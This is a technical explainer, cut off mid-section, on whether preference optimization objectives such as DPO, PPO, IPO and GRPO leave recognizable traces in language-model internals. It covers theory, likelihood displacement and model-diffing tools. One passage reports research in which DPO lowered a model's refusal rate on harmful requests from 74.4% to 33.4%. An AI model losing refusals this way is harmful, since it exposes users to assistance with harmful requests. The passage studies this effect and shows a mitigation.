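# Do different preference optimization objectives leave distinguishable fingerprints in model internals?

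## What are the training objectives, and what would count as a fingerprint?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust the same weights so that the model follows instructions and gives answers that people, or other models acting as judges, prefer. Preference optimization is the part of post-training in which the model learns from comparisons or ratings of answers, and researchers have proposed dozens of objectives for it. The question is whether the choice of objective leaves a recognizable mark inside the finished model.

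Different preference optimization objectives often seem to leave no distinguishable fingerprints in a model's outward behavior. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models with six objectives each and scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions that another language model grades. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 7.35 before this training. Five of the six objectives left its score between 7.28 and 7.39, while the sixth, ORPO, lowered it to 5.41. The five versions with similar scores still differed in their internal activity, and the pattern of differences varied between model families.

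How similar the models look also depends on the test. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school math with each of several objectives. The best and worst methods were 19.3 percentage points apart on the math test that matched the training data, but 0.47 points apart on three general reasoning benchmarks.

### The usual order of training

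In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the order of training steps that most later work follows. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a pretrained model from OpenAI, on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then collected human rankings of model answers to 33,000 prompts and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

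Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, combines those two steps into one. Current pipelines often use both DPO and reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical sequence as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert gives the example of Liquid AI's LFM2, which had a DPO-style stage before a last round of reinforcement learning. So a "DPO model" on a public website may well carry the effects of two or three objectives.

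The term "base model" is also ambiguous. It usually means a model fresh from pretraining, but in experiments on post-training it means the checkpoint where the stage under study began. Sinha and colleagues started from a public instruction-tuned model. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) started from pretrained models and ran SFT themselves, so they knew the models' full post-training history.

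### The objectives

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that response. This probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token in the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning researchers call $\pi_\theta$ the policy.

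SFT trains the model to imitate. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the example responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. The loss falls as the example tokens become more probable, and it doesn't use rejected answers. Most implementations sum over the response alone, as above, but *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) also includes the prompt's tokens.

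RLHF needs a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, a network with its own weights $\phi$ that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. The data are pairs in which a labeler preferred $y_w$ (the "winner") to $y_l$ (the "loser"). The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of preferring $y_w$ depends only on the difference in reward, through the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A reward gap of zero gives a 50% chance and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means minimizing

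$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The language model then trains on the RLHF objective proper, which is expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

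The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the SFT model. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own responses, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) justifies the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and that without a penalty the trained model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

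Generating text involves discrete choices, so developers can't simply differentiate this objective. They use reinforcement learning instead. The classic algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of tokens that did better than expected, with a clipping rule that limits each update. A separate network, called the value function or critic, estimates the expected reward and is often about as large as the language model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives response $i$ the advantage $(r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, where $r_i$ is the response's reward and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group's rewards.

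The name GRPO is also used loosely. The DeepSeekMath run used 64 responses per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04. Li used 4 responses per question, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* used 8, and both set the coefficient to zero. Setting it to zero removes the penalty for diverging from the reference model, which arguably makes it a different objective.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human labelers with a model. Each pair still has a $y_w$ and a $y_l$, and the formulas don't change, so any difference between RLHF and RLAIF models would have to come from the data. The distinction is also less clear in practice, since according to Lambert most modern DPO uses preferences labeled by a strong model. Sinha and colleagues used UltraFeedback, an early example of such a dataset, in their experiments, and Bhatia and colleagues used it in some of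 theirs.

DPO and its close relative IPO are easiest to compare through one quantity, the margin:

$$h_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

This measures how much more the trained model favors the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference model did. It starts at zero if training begins from the reference model. The two losses are

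$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\log\sigma(\beta\, h_\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the RLHF objective by replacing the reward with the log-ratio of policy to reference, so $\beta$ has the same role in both and DPO needs no separate reward model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced identity preference optimization (IPO), using $\tau$ where others write $\beta$. IPO's squared loss has a target margin, which is 5 at $\beta = 0.1$, meaning that the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one should grow by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, relative to the reference. The IPO loss rises again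 if the margin exceeds this target, whereas the DPO loss keeps shrinking as the margin grows.

Three more variants come up repeatedly:

- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) drops the pairs. It learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable and can weight the two kinds differently.
- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a term to the SFT loss that raises the odds $\pi_\theta/(1-\pi_\theta)$ of the preferred response relative to those of the rejected one. It has no reference model.
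- Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also has no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and includes a target margin $\gamma$ by which the preferred one should lead.

| Objective | What it learns from | Reference model | Source of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | example responses | no | fixed dataset |
| RLHF with PPO | reward scores | yes | the model in training |
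| GRPO | reward scores relative to a group | yes, unless the KL coefficient is zero | the model in training |
| DPO, IPO | preference pairs | yes | fixed dataset |
| KTO | single responses marked good or bad | yes | fixed dataset |
| ORPO, SimPO | preference pairs | no | fixed dataset |

### Fixed data and on-policy data

The last column of the table matters as much as the formulas. The RLHF objective averages over responses sampled from the current model, $y\sim\pi_\theta$, so its data is on-policy and changes with every update. SFT and DPO average over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ assembled before training.

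Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as starting with pairs sampled from the reference model, so the data are on-policy at the first step and become less so as the weights change. People who download a public preference dataset usually get responses that other models wrote. Developers can also generate new pairs during training and apply the DPO loss to those, and Li's training library includes such an online version. The loss and the source of the responses are therefore separate choices, but the most common comparison, PPO against DPO on a downloaded dataset, changes both at once. If the resulting models differ internally, the loss may explain little of the difference.

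### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of the experiments use transformers, so a fingerprint could appear in a transformer's components or in the vectors they compute. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then processes each position separately. Both add their output to the token's running vector, called the residual stream, and the network converts the final vector into next-token probabilities.

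The weights are the fixed numbers inside the heads and MLP blocks. Activations are the vectors those weights produce on a particular input. Training changes only the weights, but a tiny change in the weights can change the activations a lot or hardly at all.

Interpretability researchers often treat a feature, such as "this text is in French" or "this request is harmful", as a direction in activation space. The larger the residual stream's component in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Models appear to represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, so the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it is the main reason identifying features takes special tools. An objective could leave a fingerprint in the weights, in the direction or strength of features, or in the circuits, which are the sets of attention heads and MLP blocks that produce a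 given behavior.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The weakest claim is that training changed the model. A before-and-after comparison is enough to establish it, and it is almost always true because training changes the weights. A paper that finds a changed feature in a single DPO model and calls this the effect of DPO has shown only that training changed the model, since SFT on the same preferred answers might have changed the feature just as much.

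Showing that two objectives changed the model differently requires more. Both runs should start from the same checkpoint and use the same data, and the gap between them should exceed the gap between two runs that differ only in random seed. Bhatia and colleagues claim that PPO, DPO and SimPO led to different stances on contested topics when the preference data was held constant, which is a difference in behavior. Sinha and colleagues claim a difference in internals, which they call "alignment signatures".

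A difference in model internals is a fingerprint in the full sense only if an investigator can use it to identify the objective used to train a model with an unknown history. The investigator must be right much more often than chance on base models and datasets that weren't used to develop the test. The difference must appear whenever developers use one objective and be absent when they use another.

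Different effects in one experiment do not guarantee that we can identify a model's training objective. Sinha and colleagues found that preferred and rejected answers became harder to distinguish using the internal activity of Llama and Qwen models after both DPO and ORPO. An investigator who saw this change in an unknown model would need another measurement to tell which of the two objectives had caused it. The effect also varied with the model family, so its absence would not rule out either objective.

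*Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) is a precedent for recognition in a simpler setting. It trained about 16,000 small image-recognition networks with randomly chosen settings, then trained other networks to predict those settings from the weights alone. On networks not used in this second round of training, the predictions were fairly accurate for several settings, including the dataset, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) and the initialization, but not for batch size. A sample of 5,000 consecutive weights, around 5% of a typical network, already contained a lot of this information.

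Training settings can therefore leave detectable traces, but this result applies only loosely to preference optimization. All 16,000 networks used the same loss function, so the experiment didn't test whether the loss can be identified. The networks had at most about 390,000 weights and started from random values, whereas two post-trained language models typically start from the same billions of weights, which barely change during post-training. The experiment also had far more examples to learn from than Sinha and colleagues' comparison, which uses eighteen trained models.

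"Fingerprint" also has a nearly opposite meaning in work on model ownership, where a good fingerprint is one that the training objective does not affect. *AttnDiff* (2026) uses internal measurements to identify which base model a suspect model descends from, and tests whether those measurements still work after PPO and DPO.

### What else changes along with the objective

A recipe is an objective plus the data, hyperparameters and number of training steps used with it. Most comparisons are between recipes, and a recipe is surely easier to recognize than an objective alone.

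Differences in training data are the most obvious confounder. Sinha and colleagues used three versions of UltraFeedback because the methods need different formats: pairs for DPO and SimPO, several responses per prompt for PPO and GRPO, and single labeled responses for KTO. This is hard to avoid, but it means their six models did not see quite the same examples. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports DPO runs from a single SFT model on five datasets, and the choice of dataset determined whether the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose or fell. The starting model scored 52.1, DPO on the Tülu dataset raised the score to 60.3, and DPO on UltraFeedback lowered it to 49.2.

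The learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the weights move. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) trained models to be more or less repetitive. Its final SFT checkpoints came after 100 and 600 steps, while the corresponding DPO runs all stopped at 60. Li gave every objective the same learning rate. This makes the comparison cleaner, but a rate that suits one loss may be too low or too high for another. Tuning the rate separately for each objective would be just as defensible, though it would test something slightly different.

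Preference optimization can train all the weights or use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank additions to them. Li found no detectable effect of this choice on math scores at 3 billion parameters, but similar scores don't imply similar weights. Sinha and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, so the MLP weights in their models are identical under all six objectives and can't contain a fingerprint.

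The starting model is the least obvious of these factors because it can be part of the objective. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, DPO after SFT used the SFT checkpoint as its reference model, while DPO applied directly to the pretrained model used that model. The formula was the same, but the two choices of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would give the same weights different losses on the same pair of answers.

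## Should different objectives produce different models in theory?

RLHF and DPO are different procedures, but Rafailov and colleagues proved that they have the same optimum under ideal conditions. If those conditions held in practice, nobody could tell a DPO model from an RLHF model by its outputs.

### Why RLHF and DPO share an optimum

Take a single prompt $x$ and suppose that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. RLHF maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Now define a policy that reweights the reference model by the reward:

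$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

With this expression in place of the reward, the RLHF objective for any policy $\pi$ simplifies to

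$$\beta\log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the unique optimum. For example, a reward gap of 0.2 between two responses means that people choose the better one about 55% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, that gap multiplies the odds between them by $e^2$, about 7.4.

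Computing $Z(x)$ for a language model is hopeless, because the sum runs over every possible text. DPO gets around this because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

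The quantity in brackets is $\beta$ times the margin $h$. Replacing $\pi_r$ with the model in training and taking the negative log-likelihood of the observed preferences gives the DPO loss. DPO therefore fits a reward model whose reward is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and fitting that reward also fits the policy. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a log-ratio of this kind can represent any reward up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, and adding such an amount changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

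The argument assumes that the preference data cover all the responses the model could give, that the networks can represent the best reward and the best policy, and that training reaches the minimum. Real training satisfies none of these assumptions exactly. People's preferences don't have to follow the Bradley-Terry model, because Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that the two optima coincide even when they don't, as long as the reward-fitting loss has a minimum at finite rewards.

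### Responses that the data never mention

Coverage is the easiest assumption to break. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give an example with three responses and one preference pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$. The third response, $y_3$, does not appear in the data, and the reference model never produces it.

| | $y_1$ (preferred) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (not in the data) |
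|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One optimum of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the model gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive, regardless of where the remaining probability goes. A policy with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$ therefore minimizes the loss even if it puts the other 0.9 on a third response, $y_3$. PPO can't reach this policy because the reference model gives $y_3$ zero probability, so putting any probability there makes the KL penalty infinite. Xu and colleagues conclude that the policies PPO can reach are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss.

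The example depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, which language models essentially never assign. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 for the preferred, dispreferred and unseen responses. A policy that gives the preferred response 0.2 and the unseen one 0.8 still minimizes the DPO loss, whereas SFT on the preferred response reaches zero loss only when that response has probability 1. But the KL penalty no longer rules this policy out. By the formula for $\pi_r$, RLHF at $\beta = 0.1$ would produce the same 4-to-1 odds if the reward model scored the unseen response just 0.09 above the preferred one. A less dramatic difference remains, which is that RLHF ties the unseen response's probability to the reference model and to the score the reward model has to give it, while the DPO loss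 leaves that probability to be determined by the network and the optimizer.

Xu and colleagues also tested this by training small neural networks on eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored such responses too highly, but PPO with the KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

IPO can also leave the optimal policy undetermined. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when the data omit one of three responses, infinitely many policies minimize the IPO loss, because the loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the other two.

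### Limited networks and limited data

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, keep the assumptions of unlimited data and perfect optimization but drop the assumption that the networks can represent everything. They score each final policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
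|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | either can be better |

RLHF with an accurate reward model and a weak policy finds the best policy that the network can represent. DPO also uses the policy network to represent the reward, so a weak policy distorts both. A weak reward model hurts only RLHF. Such mismatches occur in practice. For example, Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

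The two methods also differ when data are limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ samples, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity reduces the error to about $k\log d/n$. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) offers a related hypothesis for why online reinforcement learning often does better than offline training: judging an answer can be easier than producing one, so a good judge may take less data to learn.

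Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires the RLHF optimum to favor the responses people prefer. This condition can fail. For example, if the reference model favors the rejected response by 20 to 1 and the reward multiplies the odds by 7.4 in the other direction, the optimum still favors the rejected response by 2.7 to 1. Yang and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF then optimize different objectives, and that a policy can lower its DPO loss while still favoring the rejected response. This is hard to reconcile with the derivation above, which doesn't need the condition. With full coverage and finite rewards, both methods should arrive at the same policy, even when that policy favors the rejected response. The condition seems more useful for testing whether the shared optimum is good than for testing whether the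 methods are equivalent.

### When the preferred response also loses probability

The DPO loss depends on the model only through the margin, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, if the rejected response's log-probability falls even more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and define it as a fall in both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses during training. The lost probability must go to other responses, which may be better or worse.

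Their simplest experiments used one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell even more, from 0.99 to 0.03, but the drop was harmless because the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

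This happens because of the model's output layer, which has one vector for each token. Training on this pair raises the tokens whose vectors point along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". What the two vectors share, presumably the idea of negation, largely cancels in that difference, and the remainder can point toward "Yes". For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's hidden states. They trained models on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, and ranking the subsets by score exactly matched ranking them by severity of displacement. In the subsets with the lowest scores, the preferred responses became more likely.

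This matters for safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of its own answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the model's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop.

Other experiments found displacement in more ordinary settings. Yin and colleagues tracked several types of response while training code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. SFT steadily raised the probability of the preferred code, while DPO lowered the probability of every response type they tracked, even when it followed SFT. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell on held-out test data.

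Displacement can serve as a fingerprint that separates DPO from SFT for someone who has the training pairs, because the SFT loss can't fall while its target responses become less likely. But Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO, and they didn't find it when they ran DPO on human-labeled refusal data. Variants with an SFT term are harder to detect this way. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora et al., 2024) points out that the SFT term in ORPO stops probability from shifting to responses outside the dataset.

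### DPO and IPO at the same β

DPO and IPO differ only in the loss they apply to the margin $h$, so they are a good test of how much the shape of a loss matters. The gradient of each loss is the gradient of $h$ times a number that depends on the current margin. For DPO that number is proportional to the weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$, and for IPO to the remaining distance $1/(2\beta) - h$. At $\beta = 0.1$:

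| Margin $h$ | DPO weight | IPO distance to target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.007 | −45 |

When the margin reaches IPO's target of 5, the DPO weight is still about three quarters of its starting value, and it never reaches zero. At a margin of 50, the distance to IPO's target is negative, so IPO reduces the margin back toward 5.

The objectives differ most when a preference is unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, one of which people always prefer. The Bradley-Terry model can fit this only with an infinite reward gap, so the DPO optimum gives the preferred response probability 1 at any $\beta$, and the KL penalty has no effect. The IPO optimum gives it probability $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 0.993 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.62 at $\beta = 1$. Preferences often appear unanimous in practice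 because most datasets have only one label per pair, even when people would prefer the chosen response only 80% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected because reward models tend to underfit, which keeps the rewards finite. If so, DPO and RLHF differ here because the reward model fits the preferences imperfectly.

The two losses can favor different responses. In an example with four responses and inconsistent preferences, IPO at $\beta = 0.1$ chose the response that beat each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO chose one that lost most of its comparisons but beat one of the others 99% of the time.

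IPO does not always get the ranking right either. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target is a margin over the reference model, so a model can have zero IPO loss on a pair and still favor the rejected response. At $\beta = 0.1$, this happens whenever the reference model favored the rejected response by more than 148 to 1. This is a small ratio for whole responses, because their probabilities are products over hundreds of tokens.

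These differences all concern the end of training. At the start every margin is zero, so DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 and IPO gives every pair a distance of 5 from its target margin. The two gradients then point in the same direction and differ only in length, which has little effect on the step taken by common optimizers such as Adam. Two runs from the same checkpoint with the same batches should therefore take almost the same first step. They separate only as the margins of different pairs grow apart, and DPO runs often stop after only a few passes through the data.

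### One gradient, different coefficients and samples

The same comparison extends to the other objectives. *DeepSeekMath* showed that SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO updates share one form, which Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, also use. Leaving out the averaging over response length, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} c_t \,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

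The gradient on the right is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of token $y_t$. The coefficient $c_t$ determines how far to go in that direction, and a negative coefficient makes the token less likely. The objectives differ in the coefficient and in the source of $y$:

| Objective | Coefficient $c_t$ | Source of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 for every token | example responses |
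| DPO | $+\beta\sigma(-\beta h)$ for the preferred response, $-\beta\sigma(-\beta h)$ for the rejected one | fixed pairs |
| PPO | estimated advantage of each token | the model in training |
| GRPO | advantage of the response within its group | the model in training |

(The last two rows leave out clipping and the KL penalty.)

Each objective updates the model with a weighted sum of token log-probability gradients, so it can leave a distinctive mark only through the tokens it selects and the sign and size of their weights. SFT never directly lowers the probability of a response. DPO gives the two responses in a pair equal and opposite weights, so any part of the gradient they share cancels. Online reinforcement learning raises the probability of some responses and lowers that of others, but it trains on text that the model already produces.

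The source of the responses $y$ can matter more than the loss formula. Shi and colleagues proved that when pairs are sampled suitably from the current model, the gradient of online DPO approximates the RLHF gradient, up to a scale factor for each prompt. The approximation can break down when the model's implicit reward fits the true reward badly. Conversely, the same loss can have different optima depending on where the responses came from. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the IPO optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference model and the distribution that supplied the responses.

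### The path through training

In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the paths that DPO and PPO take during training. They trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback with each method and recorded each finished model's answers to a separate set of questions. At earlier checkpoints, they took the dot product of the gradient of the training loss and the gradient of the negative log-probability of those final answers. A positive value means that the training step at that checkpoint made the final answers more likely.

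The value stayed clearly positive throughout DPO training, so training kept moving toward the same target. For PPO it stayed close to zero and slightly negative, so most steps contributed little to the final answers and some worked against them. Wang and colleagues describe the target as stable in DPO and moving in PPO.

They also split each loss into the part that raises probabilities and the part that lowers them. Early in DPO training, raising the preferred responses moved the model toward its final answers, and lowering the rejected ones worked against that movement. From around step 3,500, lowering the rejected responses also moved the model toward those answers, and after about step 5,500 raising the preferred ones worked against it. In PPO, by contrast, the raising part consistently moved the model toward its final answers, and the lowering part offset that movement.

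This is decent evidence that the two methods follow different paths during training, but PPO's target could change simply because PPO keeps generating new responses. The measure also sums contributions from all the weights, so it can't show whether the two methods changed different layers.

### From outputs to internals

The theorems above about a shared optimum concern the probabilities $\pi(y\mid x)$, not the weights $\theta$, and many settings of the weights give the same probabilities. In the simplest case, shuffling the units in an MLP block and reordering the next matrix to match leaves the output unchanged. Fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint is unlikely to cause such a shuffle, because the weights move so little. More realistically, to stop a model from producing some kind of answer, training could weaken the feature behind it in an early layer, or leave the feature alone and change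 the later weights that respond to it. The outputs could be nearly identical while the internals are quite different. So even if RLHF and DPO reached exactly the same optimum, the resulting models could differ internally, in ways that depend on the path through training.

Different losses may still produce similar internals. DPO and IPO updates initially point in the same direction, and online DPO with the right sampling nearly follows the RLHF gradient. The theory suggests that DPO and IPO models trained briefly on the same pairs will be among the hardest to tell apart. SFT and DPO models should be easier to tell apart, since only DPO pushes down the probability of rejected responses. PPO and offline DPO models should also be easier, though the difference may come more from the sampling than from the loss.

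## How are two models compared internally, and how much do reruns differ?

Testing the predictions from theory requires measuring how much two models differ internally, then applying the same measure to two models trained with the same recipe. Researchers call comparing models internally "model diffing" and have built many tools for it. Until recently, hardly anyone measured how much models trained with the same recipe differ.

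### Weights, probes and features

The most direct comparison subtracts one model's weights from the other's. For a weight matrix $W$, the weight delta is $\Delta W = W_{\text{trained}} - W_{\text{base}}$. It shows how far training moved the matrix, how many entries stayed the same, and whether two runs moved it in the same direction. The delta is exact and needs no test prompts, but it is hard to interpret because the effect of a weight change depends on the activations that reach it. LoRA also limits the delta's rank. A rank-16 adapter produces a delta of rank 16 or less under any objective, so a low rank is not evidence about the objective in that case.

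Linear probes use activations instead. A researcher collects the residual-stream vector $h$ for many labeled inputs, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits $w$ and $b$ so that $\sigma(w\cdot h + b)$ predicts the label. If the probe does better on one model than on another, the label is easier to recover from a weighted sum of the first model's activations. The model may not use that information, however, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists probing among the tools that find correlations. A probe can also detect only the properties that the researcher chose to label.

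A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained without labels, that approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, $h \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$. Each direction $d_j$ may correspond to a feature, and nearly all of the weights $z_j$ are zero on any given input. Earlier work cited in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that two autoencoders trained on identical data share only about 30% of their features, so training a separate autoencoder for each model would make the comparison unreliable. A common solution is to train one autoencoder on the base model and apply it to every model derived from that base.

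A dictionary trained on the base model reconstructs activations better than it reconstructs the differences between models. Chen and colleagues used one such dictionary on a base model, an SFT model and a GRPO model, and it explained about 94% of the variance in each. But most of that variance is common to all three. The cosine similarity between the true change in activations and the change in the dictionary's reconstruction was only 0.32 for SFT and 0.26 for GRPO, where 1 would mean the same direction. An objective could therefore leave a mark that a base-trained dictionary largely misses.

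### Crosscoders and their artifacts

A crosscoder fits one dictionary to both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Both models process the same text, and each feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j$ but two directions, one per model:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

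(Each sum also has a constant offset.) If only the chat model has a feature, the base model has no use for its direction, so $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should shrink to zero. Researchers can then sort features by the relative length of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A value near 1 marks a chat-only feature, a value near 0 a base-only feature, and a value near 0.5 a shared one.

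*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that many features labeled "chat-only" exist in both models. The original sparsity penalty, which is proportional to $\sum_j f_j\,(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$, causes this mislabeling by producing two artifacts.

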